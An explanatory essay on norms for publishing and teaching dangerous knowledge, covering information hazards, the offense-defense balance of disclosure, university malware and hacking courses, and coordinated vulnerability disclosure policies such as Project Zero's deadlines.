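# Norms for teaching and publishing dangerous capability knowledge in AI research

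## How publishing or teaching can raise or lower the risk of misuse

Technical knowledge often helps people who want to cause harm as well as people who want to prevent it. For example, an explanation of how a computer virus spreads helps both people who write viruses and engineers who have to stop them. Universities, journals, companies and governments have therefore developed norms, many of them unwritten, about who may learn such things, in how much detail and how soon. These norms differ by field. Researchers who find software flaws publish a great deal, while nuclear weapons designers publish almost nothing. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have borrowed practices from several older fields, especially computer security, but still disagree about which ones suit AI.

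Dangerous capability knowledge is technical knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm, whatever its author intended. Most of it is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. It is a small part of a much wider category that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and classified in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, which includes even the risk of spoiling a football match for a friend by revealing the result.

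Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from research on making them safe. Its link to harm is less direct than that of instructions for an attack. A paper on training models more cheaply contains no such instructions, but it may hasten the development of a system that could supply them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists skill at AI research and development among the potentially dangerous capabilities to test for in AI systems, alongside dual-use cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge.

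### The forms that knowledge takes

A discovery can be shared in several forms, which carry different risks. The idea alone may be enough for a skilled reader. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, from which a suitably prepared team could work out the details. Just knowing that a bomb had worked would also have encouraged imitators. With a full method, the reader does not have to work out the details. Code lets people use the method even if they do not understand it. Data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, provide details that a reader could not work out by reasoning, and a trained AI model provides the results of computation that many groups could not afford. Hands-on teaching passes on practical skills that written accounts omit, because a teacher can see a student's mistakes and correct them.

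Repeating information that is already public can still do harm. Someone who wants to do damage has to search through many possible methods, and a publication that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can create the same hazard, because an adversary may infer that the information is worth having. For example, *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom describes as rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

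### What publication changes for attackers

Bostrom catalogued the hazards without weighing them against the benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) attempted part of that weighing in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, prompted by a dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They ask whether a given disclosure will help attackers more than it helps defenders. They list factors that affect the answer but give no formula for combining them.

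The first factor on the attackers' side is counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. Publication changes little when that chance is high. Attackers may make the discovery independently, depending on their expertise and resources, and one who does may share it with many others.

Researchers often justify publishing a result by saying that a rival group may be about to publish it, or that the existing literature may already contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should disregard this reason, because rivals can reason the same way and then nobody holds back. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Later work on AI models that anyone can download does consider what is already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) judges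 a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what was already possible, and holds that the incomplete risk assessments in earlier studies could not by themselves demonstrate any added harm. Marginal risk seems the right measure for a single release, but a field that applied it paper by paper could publish a dangerous method through a series of papers that each look harmless. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess the whole family of methods to which a paper contributes. For example, work on generating images later proved useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornography.

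Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Some never follow the scientific literature, or cannot understand it. A paper may contain everything needed to do harm, or it may be one part of a project that also requires money, equipment and years of other learning. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers. For example, the design of a detection system can show them how to evade it.

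AI systems are now changing how much expertise people need to misuse research in other fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that large language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. This does not establish that a novice could do the corresponding work in a laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. If models can give such help, existing papers that only specialists could once have used become more dangerous.

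### What publication changes for defenders

A publication can give defenders an insight or a warning. Its value to them depends partly on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway. A warning about the single, obvious way to misuse a technology is redundant, but news of one weakness in a system with many hidden ones is valuable. Defenders must also be able to absorb the knowledge and act on it, which is far easier for a large technology company than for a school or a small clinic.

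Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem. They draw on the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source software with military defences. Publishing code brings in programmers who find and fix its flaws, whereas an army that published the location of its land mines would learn little in return. Even among researchers, a published weakness may draw people towards further attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) found that security venues published more papers on attacks than on defences, while AI venues were close to even, with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers. The leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML each had more papers on defence. These counts do not show whether any particular attack paper prompted a defence, but they suggest that a research community's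 customs affect how much protective work follows a disclosure.

None of that work helps if no effective solution exists. A weakness may lie in a superficial feature that an engineer can change, or in the fundamentals of the system. Detecting an attack protects defenders only if it lets them stop or deter the attacker. Some technologies overwhelm any defence. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without giving either a way to protect its own.

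The last factor is how hard it is to spread a solution, where one exists. A website's owner can change its code once for everybody, but other remedies require millions of people to act, and perhaps to buy new hardware or give up a convenient habit.

### Who gains most from a publication

Publication makes the greatest difference to people who can apply a result but could not have discovered it, because the least capable readers cannot use it and the most capable could have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and it applies to both attackers and defenders.

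The range of people who can misuse a result only because it was published depends on what the researchers release. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, that range includes almost every expert. If the researchers release working attack code, it includes people with hardly any expertise. A paper's central insight is most useful to strong groups that had narrowly missed it. Its code is most useful to weaker groups that could not have written their own, and a trained model is most useful to anyone who lacked the money to train one.

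Authors can therefore publish some forms and hold back others. For example, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how public posts can influence the sources that AI search tools cite. It reports its measurements, arguing that manipulators could already buy the know-how commercially while defenders needed figures to set priorities. It withholds the templates for generating content and other tools that would have made manipulation easier. The separation is imperfect, since other people often write code for a paper that was published without it.

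Withholding delays only those who have no other source. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) built a simple model of this for the release of AI systems. Each group obtains a substitute for the withheld system at a random time, at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release would raise the group's chance of having the capability by then by the same amount. Commey's baseline assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Immediate release would therefore raise the chance of having the capability within one year by 39 percentage points for the adversaries, 50 for the defenders, and 100 for an opportunistic attacker with no other route.

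These rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. The results also don't support release in every case, since each of the four policies in Commey's simulations, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, came out best under some settings. But they do show why an argument that considers only the most sophisticated adversary is incomplete. A restriction that barely hinders a state agency may still stop a great many amateurs, or delay hospitals longer than it delays the agency.

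### An invented example

In this invented example, 1,000 people want to attack a certain kind of computer system. One hundred of them can find a flaw in the system alone, 50 more could use the flaw if someone published it, and the other 850 can do neither. One unit of exposure means one able attacker with every target open to attack, so exposure is 100 units without publication or a patch.

Publication raises the number of able attackers from 100 to 150. If it leads to a patch covering 90% of targets, exposure falls to 15 units (150 × 0.1). If no patch is possible, exposure rises to 150. Publication breaks even if the patch covers one third of targets, because 150 × ⅔ = 100. If the patch covers less than that, not publishing would have been safer. The example also attributes the patch entirely to publication. If the software's maker had produced the same patch after a private warning, and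 the flaw had stayed secret, exposure would have fallen to 10 units (100 × 0.1) because there would still have been only 100 able attackers.

Coverage of 90% is optimistic, at least in the first weeks. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a United States government list of those that attackers already exploit. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. At 26% coverage, exposure in the invented example would be 111 units, slightly worse than not publishing. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) counts individual instances of such flaws and gives a more favourable picture: 35% remained open 28 days after the flaw joined the list, and 9% stayed open in the long run. Those shares would leave about 53 units of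 exposure after four weeks and 14 in the long run, whereas the 50 new attackers can begin on the day of publication. (Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied data for Verizon's study and promotes automated repair, so it has no motive to understate the backlog.)

### A software bug and a building full of locks

Mechanical locks take longer to fix than even slowly patched software. In *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (2003), the computer scientist Matt Blaze applied code-breaking methods to the locks of offices, colleges and apartment blocks where one master key opens every door. Someone with an ordinary key and access to the lock it fitted could work out the shape of the master key, with little skill and without leaving evidence. In a public fact sheet, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), Blaze conceded that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short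 of replacing the system with one that had no master key.

AT&T, Blaze's employer, thought the danger serious enough to alert police across the country. *Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003) reported that a police consultant had given the instructions to a 15-year-old, who made a master key. It also quoted Lloyd Seliber, an instructor at the lock company Schlage, who said that the weakness had existed for 150 years and that he taught the technique to locksmiths. Locksmiths played the matter down in the trade press that March. *Key Control Gains New Urgency* (Windle) quoted Seliber calling it one of the lesser risks of master keying, and another company's technical director saying that an attacker would first need some knowledge of the trade.

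Many locksmiths would therefore have known about the attack without the paper, and Blaze suspected the same of burglars and curious students, but few of the people who bought the locks would have known. Blaze told Schwartz, "There's no way to warn the good guys without also alerting the bad guys." By then a draft that Blaze had sent to colleagues for comment had leaked onto the internet, which further weakened the case for silence. But the warning left most building managers with poor options. Few firms sold locks that resisted the attack, and workers would have to change locks one at a time. By Seliber's account, buyers often chose something cheaper even when a precaution added only 1 or 2% to the cost of a door.

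Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to show how much the argument for disclosing software flaws depends on patches being cheap. In the invented example, a building that kept its old locks would end nearer to 150 units than to 15. Blaze's reply to the angry locksmiths, *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), gives a reason to publish anyway. The trade had reportedly known of the weakness for over fifty years without warning its customers, who went on buying inferior locks while better designs failed in the market. Disclosure could do little for doors already installed, but it let the next buyer choose a different lock. Neither side offered a count of break-ins, so it is unclear from the dispute whether the paper increased burglary.

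### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse. Accidents can also cause harm, as when a careless laboratory releases a disease or a student writes a supposedly harmless computer worm that spreads out of control. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could extend the framework to accidents by replacing attackers with negligent users. The remedy would often differ, though, because the fault would lie in the technology itself, and its makers might fix it before publishing.

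They also set aside harms that come from a technology spreading through a whole society, such as unemployment or military instability. Harms from competitive races are of this kind. Bostrom describes a country that is already far ahead in weapons and whose discoveries leak to its rivals faster as its lead grows. More research may then leave the lead unchanged while both sides get weapons that make war more destructive sooner than they otherwise would. AI capability research could do damage in a similar way even if every reader obeyed the law.

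The largest omission from Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is the general benefit of science. Open publication contributes to economic growth, lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing and sustains cooperation across borders. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore call the framework one input to a decision about publication norms, since a result that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing. Bostrom goes further, writing that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Restrictions on information have often served the interests of those who impose them, and people whose status depends on access to secrets are poor judges of what should stay secret. Bostrom also observes that the strongest argument for uncompromising openness may itself rest on an information hazard, because once scholars permit convenient exceptions, they may lose the habit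 of truthful reporting.

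## University courses in virus writing and hacking

Teaching passes on dangerous skills more effectively than publishing does, but it also allows more control over who learns them. A lecturer can choose students, watch them work and fail them, while a journal's editors cannot choose who reads it. Universities began to argue publicly about how to use that control when a few computer scientists had their students write viruses.

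### The University of Calgary, 2003

In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course called Computer Viruses and Malware (malicious software), which John Aycock, an assistant professor, would teach that autumn. *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class* (Fisher, 2003) reported that the university described the course as the first of its kind in Canada. Universities in the United States and Europe already taught students about malware, according to ITBusiness.ca, but Calgary's students would create it themselves as coursework, under controlled laboratory conditions. Aycock believed that a professional who wanted to stop viruses should also be able to write one.

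*College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate* (Gaudin, 2003) reported that only the University of Calgary's fourth-year computer science students could enrol in the course, although inquiries had come from as far away as the University of Hong Kong. The course was not available online. It would begin with ethics, law and security, and the university planned to bring in a lawyer, a philosopher and someone from law enforcement. Ken Barker, the head of computer science, told Times Higher Education that the university would keep the facilities locked and staffed.

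The anti-virus industry still objected. Two of its professional groups argued in a joint statement, quoted in eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, that the internet already held enough viruses for students to dissect. More than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against the course. In *School without thought* (2003), the trade magazine Virus Bulletin mocked the university's talk of training "the leaders of tomorrow". The anti-virus companies Sophos and Trend Micro said they would not hire anyone who had taken the class.

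The critics objected that teaching students to write viruses was unnecessary and dangerous. Graham Cluley of Sophos said that none of the company's staff who had stopped malicious code had ever needed to write a new virus. His colleague Chris Belthoff asked what would happen if a student's virus escaped from the laboratory, and what graduates would later do with the skill.

Dan Seneker, who handled the university's community relations, answered that nobody would spend $40,000 and wait years for a fourth-year course to become a criminal, and that anyone who wanted to would find another way. This argument is persuasive about people who already intend harm. It is much weaker for a student who enrols in good faith and is tempted later, and it does not cover accidents. Keith Rhodes, chief technologist at the audit office of the United States Congress, thought the course could be a good idea if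 the university handled it properly. Rhodes compared the skill to a large firearm, which an instructor should not hand over without teaching people when not to use it.

One reader who wrote to Virus Bulletin to defend the course predicted that such hostility would probably force Aycock to stop, but the course expanded. Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005) reported that students would now also write spam and spyware programs, and then software to fight them. The precautions included security cameras and a ban on outside electronic devices. The industry was friendlier this time. In EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*, the head of the filtering company SurfControl said it would prefer to hire an engineer who had already studied spam and spyware. Aycock and Barker also described their precautions in a paper, *Creating a Secure Computer Virus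 Laboratory*, whose author note calls the course "infamous".

In 2008 Virus Bulletin published another article on the affair, *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, by Ford and Allen, who taught malware courses at the Florida Institute of Technology. They wrote that Aycock's classes and students appeared to have caused "no immediate damage", and that many of the magazine's readers had since met Aycock and found him reasonable. Five years without a known incident counts against the more alarming predictions of 2003, but it is weak evidence about individual students, because anyone who misused the training had good reason to hide it.

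### Sonoma State and its ethics adviser

Ford and Allen wrote in response to a new dispute. In August 2008 *Newsweek* profiled George Ledin, a professor at Sonoma State University in California, whose students wrote malware such as Trojan horses and keyloggers, which record what a person types. Ledin had argued since 2005 that teaching computer security without malware was like looking for cures without studying diseases. In an interview for Patrizio's *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class* (2008), he said virus writers did not need the course and would not take it.

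Ledin also accused the anti-virus companies of treating malware as their private business, and wanted open academic research on it, as had happened with encryption in the 1990s. Randy Abrams of the anti-virus company ESET replied that the company's trade secrets gave it a competitive edge, and that writing a virus taught students nothing about detecting one. Abrams added that any student past the first few courses should be able to write one anyway, because it was not difficult. If so, the exercise was probably a poor use of class time, but it can't have added much to the students' ability to do harm, which conflicts with the industry's other complaint that the exercise was dangerous.

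The philosopher John Sullins was the ethics adviser for Ledin's course and described the role in *A Case Study in Malware Research Ethics Education* (2014). He took seriously the risk to students' characters. To take apart a malicious program, a researcher has to think like the criminal who wrote it, and with practice may lose the ability to make good choices, like an undercover officer corrupted by long contact with crime. Students therefore had to learn to keep the criminal's way of thinking separate from their own.

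Instructors had no ready-made ethics syllabus for these courses. Computer ethicists had long treated malware only as something to discourage, and medical ethics was too closely tied to medicine to transfer well. Students also could not rely on the law or a university ethics board to settle hard cases. For example, researchers sometimes take control of a network of infected computers to study it. Most thought it was enough to leave the computers' owners no worse off, but Sullins and colleagues had criticised that standard. The owners do not know they are part of a study, and the researchers have to make decisions affecting them as they go along.

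The ethics teaching began with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, and then covered the major ethical theories. It drew on virtue ethics, which concerns a person's character, for situations too new or urgent for rules. Sullins assessed students through discussion and examination, and planned to have them justify the ethics of their methods in each project. The students also wrote a statement of their personal ethos. The technical precautions included a closed network of four operating systems on which a student could test malware.

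Sullins thought these personal codes were more decisive than any code an institution could write, because the individual programmer chooses how to use the skill. That seems right for the years after graduation, when no lecturer is watching. But an exam can only show that a student can reason about ethics when a grade depends on it. Sullins called the course a successful example of adding ethics to malware teaching, but offered no evidence about what its graduates went on to do.

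### Vetting, isolation and promises

Sujeet Shenoi, at the University of Tulsa in Oklahoma, relied on selecting the students. A news feature, *The ethics of teaching Hacking 101* (2014), described a programme that included two courses on attacking industrial control systems and one on analysing and creating malware. Shenoi's students tried to break into the systems that run gas pipelines and power grids, with the energy companies' permission. They also learned to write programs like Stuxnet, the worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant.

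Shenoi accepted only students who intended to work for the United States government and whose records would qualify them for a security clearance. Shenoi interviewed every applicant and their parents, and sent 15 to 20 students a year to the National Security Agency or the CIA. The students reported any flaws they found to the companies concerned or to the government, without payment.

Of the controls that universities tried, this one deals most directly with students who mean harm or might be bought. But Arthur Conklin of the University of Houston, who opposed teaching attack skills widely, pointed out that nobody could vet students this way on a mass scale. Shenoi's rule also keeps graduates out of the private sector, where companies have to defend many of the systems that attackers target. Shenoi accepted this restriction, comparing the skills to Stinger missiles, which private citizens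 have no reason to learn to use.

Vetting also doesn't determine how the employer will use the skill, so even a loyal graduate could contribute to harm. Some experts in the same feature worried that the government was stockpiling flaws for its own attacks instead of reporting them to software makers, which would leave everyone else's computers less secure.

Other universities admitted students more freely but controlled where they practised. In *Is Teaching Hacking in Academia Ethical?*, Gröbert, Kornau and Pimenidis described a course that RWTH Aachen University in Germany had run since 2004. Students attacked a network of virtual machines, which they could reach only through an encrypted connection that verified their identity. The lecturers chose little-known weaknesses so that students could not simply download a tool to do the homework, and they gave bonus marks for elegant solutions.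 Every course included legal and ethical advice.

Once a year, the Aachen students did an exercise outside the virtual network, in which they had to write to a real person while pretending to be the course's teacher. They passed if the reply showed that the person had been fooled. The organisers picked someone they knew well who had a sense of humour, and had to explain everything afterwards. At Ruhr University Bochum, which began a similar course in 2007, students in one project acted as small crime syndicates and developed a worm for Windows computers. The role-play led to discussion of the ethics as well as the technique.

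A closed network protects other people from mistakes and attacks during the exercise, but it doesn't prevent students from trying the same thing elsewhere. Gröbert and colleagues conceded that the potential for abuse was "non-negligible", but estimated the probability as low. Their main reason came from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which about a quarter of people come to act on considered ideas of justice and social utility. They supposed that most students, with guidance, would soon do so too. This is a hopeful guess about students in general, and they had no data on how their own students behaved. They also acknowledged that the claimed benefit, better defenders, had not yet been proven empirically.

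Florida Tech went further and taught its course without malware. At the start of the semester, Ford and Allen's students signed an ethics statement that forbade them to write any. They learned from simulations of how malware spreads and from harmless programs that imitated one feature of a virus, such as its ability to hide from the operating system. The students did well in exams, and Ford and Allen knew of no malware incidents. Ford and Allen granted that live malware might have one teaching advantage, because students pay attention when they feel they are being let in on restricted knowledge. But they knew of no study that had measured this effect, and judged that it did not justify the risk of malware escaping.

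A signed promise is useful mainly against ignorance of the rules. Hynninen, in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, cites earlier work which found that most students did not know their university's rules on acceptable computer use. A student who has signed a statement can no longer claim not to have known them, and the university has firmer grounds for discipline. The promise will not stop someone who is willing to break it, and it does not help if the course itself requires forbidden tools. In 2004, *Is it Safe?* warned that software for cracking passwords or recording keystrokes could violate campus rules even when a lecturer had assigned it, and recommended isolating the students who used it.

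Most universities teach ethics alongside technique. *The Ethics of Hacking* (Radziwill, Romano et al., 2015) argues that this is a reason to bring hacking into the classroom, because hackers will exist whatever universities do, and those who teach themselves are less likely to give ethics the same attention. Ethics teaching is the control best suited to honest students who might do something questionable, such as testing a stranger's website without permission in order to help. It may have no effect on people who aren't interested. The lecturer David Brumley discussed ethics in class at Carnegie Mellon University, but George Hotz, a star of the university's hacking team, told the 2014 feature's reporters, "I'm not big on ethics." Hotz had learned mostly from the internet and from experimenting.

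### What students did with the skills

The most direct evidence of misuse comes from United Arab Emirates University, where Zouheir Trabelsi taught students to attack local networks. *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (2011) describes his exercises in blocking or intercepting other users' traffic. The students practised in an isolated laboratory, but each time they did the exercise, the number of malicious packets (small units of data) sent from their own laptops over the university's main network increased "considerably". The students' overall performance on the course also improved.

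A second exercise taught a different attack on the switches that direct traffic within a network. *Switch's CAM table poisoning attack* (2012) reports that malicious traffic aimed at the university's own switches again rose considerably each time students tried the attack. Trabelsi and McCoey later combined logs of malicious activity with student surveys in *Ethical hacking in information security curricula*, and concluded that students who had learned hands-on attack skills might well misuse them.

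The logs are more informative than an opinion survey because they record behaviour, and because the increase came back after each exercise, which makes coincidence less likely. The pattern is what one would expect if isolation protected the campus only during the class. But the summaries of the 2011 and 2012 studies describe the increase only as considerable, without giving a figure. The number of packets is also a poor guide to the number of offenders, since one student repeating the homework in a dormitory could send thousands of packets with an attack tool. The counts also cannot separate malice from curiosity, or show whether the misuse lasted beyond the term.

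Even so, Trabelsi did not conclude that universities should stop. The 2011 and 2012 papers both call for every security course to include basic discussion of law and ethics. *Using network packet generators and Snort rules* again reported better student performance and a "major ethical concern", and listed steps universities could take to reduce their liability. *Virtualization based ethical educational platform* describes a simulated network for practising attacks that overwhelm a computer with traffic. Students finished more of the exercises in fewer hours on it than in a physical laboratory. That makes a safe laboratory easier to provide, but students still learn how to attack. *Teaching DNS spoofing attack* describes a more recent exercise in a controlled virtual network, which improved student performance and again "raised significant ethical issues".

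For *When Good Ninjas Turn Bad*, Cook, Conti and Raymond (2012) interviewed instructors in academic and government programmes about real cases of student misconduct. They assumed that some students would misuse what they learned whatever their teachers did, and advised instructors on limiting the damage and turning an incident into a lesson. Interviews about known incidents can help explain how students go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because they leave out the students who behaved and the incidents nobody noticed.

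Press reports of student hackers are even less useful. Radziwill and colleagues collected several, including a student at Purdue University who changed grades and one at Georgia Tech who put an insult in a rival university's online football calendar. Nobody reported whether the Georgia Tech student had learned the skill in class or as a hobby. Another student, accused of breaking into Canada's tax agency, had hacked a school board's computers at 14 and gone unpunished. The student's lawyer blamed that early experience, which came well before any university course.

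Hynninen examined 110 reflections that students on a Finnish introductory course wrote over four years about what they had learned. The course mostly taught offensive skills, with exercises that included cracking passwords and building ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Yet 82 of the reflections described defensive skills or knowledge, 54 described offensive ones, and some described both. Sixty-four students wrote about learning to defend systems. In the final year Hynninen added questions about the legal and illicit uses of each tool, which may have led students to write more about ethics.

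These results are mildly reassuring, but the students were writing for course credit and for their teacher, so few would have admitted planning a crime. Hynninen also reviewed earlier research and found mostly anecdotal evidence for claims that courses turn students into criminals, and few studies of whether students used their skills responsibly.

Manne (2026), in *To hack or not to hack, that is the ethical question*, describes a University at Buffalo survey that gives more reason for concern. Researchers asked more than 500 undergraduates about their ethical outlook and their interest in different kinds of hacking. Students interested in legal, authorised hacking tended also to be interested in illegal hacking and in the ambiguous kind that activists practise. Lawrence Sanders, one of the researchers, suggested that authorised practice can gradually make illegitimate hacking feel routine.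 The survey cannot confirm that, because it measured interest and not conduct, and the same curiosity might draw a person to all three kinds before any training.

Sanders called screening tests essential, but if interest in illegal hacking and interest in legal hacking go together, a test that rejected everyone attracted to illegal hacking would also reject many of the people keenest to do the legal work. The survey also found that students were less interested in hacking when they thought they would probably be caught, which is an argument for monitoring campus networks and telling students about it. That belief also reduced their interest in legal hacking, so heavy surveillance might put off future defenders.

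To find out whether courses cause misuse, researchers would have to compare students who took one with similar students who did not, ideally following both groups for some years after graduation. None of these studies reports such a comparison. Judging by Trabelsi's logs, hands-on exercises probably lead to some misuse in the short term, but it is still unknown whether they produce more criminals than there would otherwise have been.

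### From scandal to ordinary coursework

In 2011 Trabelsi wrote that defensive techniques still dominated security teaching but that offensive ones were winning widespread approval. By 2023, Hynninen described offensive exercises as commonplace. A change in employers' attitudes was probably important, since the companies that had threatened not to hire Calgary's graduates in 2003 were soon part of an industry short of trained people. Radziwill and colleagues report that Ronald Pike consulted 206 security professionals for *The “Ethics” of Teaching Ethical Hacking* and found unanimous support for including hacking in the curriculum.

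Pike's respondents wanted more than an ethics lecture, and recommended introducing students to law-abiding hackers and legal professionals, entering them in competitions that required ethical reasoning, recognising their successes and continuing to develop their skills. These measures are meant to give students a reputation and colleagues they would not want to lose. Unlike a locked laboratory, these can keep influencing students after they graduate, although they will have less influence on a student who stays at the edge of the group.

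As the subject became ordinary, some universities stopped controlling who could learn it. The Czech Technical University in Prague offers a free security course that is open to anyone, whereas Calgary had refused even computer science students from other universities. *Man-in-the-Middle (MITM)*, a chapter by Decator and Heath Van Horn in a university textbook that anyone can read online, has students carry out two common network attacks in a test environment so that they will recognise them later. Open teaching can reach the administrator of a small clinic who could never have enrolled at Tulsa, but the teachers cannot select their students or notice when one starts to misuse what they learn.

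Defenders of openness usually argue that attackers will learn anyway. Advocates of hacking courses also argue, as Hynninen notes, that universities should teach the practical skills because students cannot easily pick them up on their own. Both claims can be true, but only of different people. An open course matters most to people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", here the half-interested students who would never have taught themselves. Most of them probably want a job in security. The case for open courses depends on how many do not, and on how much damage those students could do with what a beginners' course teaches.

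## How security researchers disclose software flaws

A security researcher who finds an unknown flaw in widely used software has to decide whom to tell. Babbush and Neven (2026), who faced this choice over a quantum attack on cryptocurrencies, describe the two extreme positions in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. Supporters of no disclosure argue that publicising a flaw teaches criminals how to exploit it. Supporters of full disclosure want the finder to publish everything, so that users can protect themselves and the software's maker has a reason to fix the flaw. Most of the field has settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or a deadline.

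### Why researchers began to set deadlines

Software vendors often did little about flaws reported to them privately. Google's Project Zero team looks for unknown flaws in software, including other companies' software. Project Zero (2019) recounts that its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed. Slow fixes do more harm when attackers also know about the flaws, and Project Zero had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same ones.

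Some companies have not replied to researchers who reported flaws in their products. At the DefCon hacker conference in 2016, the researcher Anthony Rose reported that 12 of 16 brands of Bluetooth door lock had serious security flaws. *An Ethics Assignment for Cybersecurity courses* (Houshmand, 2019) says that only one of the manufacturers Rose had contacted responded. Another shut down its website but kept selling its lock on Amazon.

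Researchers whom vendors ignore may also publish out of frustration. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from researchers to vendors, gives this as a reason in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for announcing flaws that have no fix yet. It argues that without a responsible channel, people often feel they have to go public to force a vendor to act. CERT/CC (2000) introduced a 45-day deadline that October. Government Technology quoted the security specialist Alan Paller, who said that waiting 45 days for a vendor's fix helped "the bad guys", since they did not need that long. Paller also conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

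### From private report to publication

On 30 October 2026 Project Zero reported a flaw in macOS, Apple's computer operating system. Such a report gives the vendor a detailed technical description so that it can reproduce the problem, then write and test a patch (a code change that removes the flaw). By 3 November the flaw was on *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of pending reports. The list showed that Apple had received a report about part of macOS and that its 90-day deadline would expire on 28 January 2027, but it did not describe how the flaw worked.

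Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied on the day of the report, the publication date depended on when Apple released a patch. If Apple released one on 16 December (day 47), Project Zero would give users 30 days to install it and publish the details on 15 January (day 77). If Apple had no patch by 28 January (day 90), Project Zero would publish that day, unless a fix was due within the next two weeks.

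Vendors usually announce a patch in a public advisory, which tells users what to install. CERT/CC also writes advisories and, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, typically shows the vendor and the finder a draft one to two weeks before publication. The draft comes with a CVE number, a standard identifier for the flaw. The finder may then release the full technical detail, sometimes with code that demonstrates the flaw. Project Zero does this even after a fix, because defenders can use the detail to check that the patch works and to detect attacks. Attackers quickly work out the flaw by studying the patch anyway.

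When many products contain a flawed component, a patch from the component's vendor is not enough, because the makers of those products must also adopt it. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when, for example, a chip maker has a fix ready but device makers have not yet put it into their products. Project Zero started its public list in July 2025 partly to alert those companies that a fix was coming.

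Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, required a much larger effort in 2026. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, reports that the security firm Calif found one of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. The response took two months. The people who maintain PHP's code led the repair, while Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

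OpenAI has since proposed a standard procedure based on the PHP response. Under it, maintainers confirm the flaw, build a fix, and then warn the organisations that need time to prepare. For example, a hosting company might test a stopgap, and a security firm might write rules to block malicious traffic. Governments hear next, then a wider group of operators, and finally the public gets the patch and guidance. Each participant receives only what its job requires, from signs of an attack in network logs to working attack code.

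Project Zero is more wary of early warnings and by default refuses to share its reports with third parties. It has seen such sharing increase the risk of leaks, slow down patches, and include some organisations but not others on inconsistent grounds. OpenAI has acknowledged the risk of leaks and asked maintainers and operators how to weigh it. For a component as widespread as PHP, some early warning seems worth the risk, because without it every hosting company would start work on the same day that attackers could begin studying the patch.

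### Deadlines and exceptions

CERT/CC still publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It can also decline to publish. CERT/CC thinks the 45-day deadline is difficult for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help.

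On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when or whether the vendor fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero had tried a flat 90 days in 2020, and Willis (2021) then announced an extra 30 days to give users time to install patches. The new policy removes those 30 days and the 14-day grace period for late fixes.

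A few exceptions remain. If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero normally gives the vendor seven days, following Google's rule for such cases. It may also publish early if the details are already public, and will if the vendor asks. In rare cases it allows more time, as when it extended the deadline to 216 days for the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

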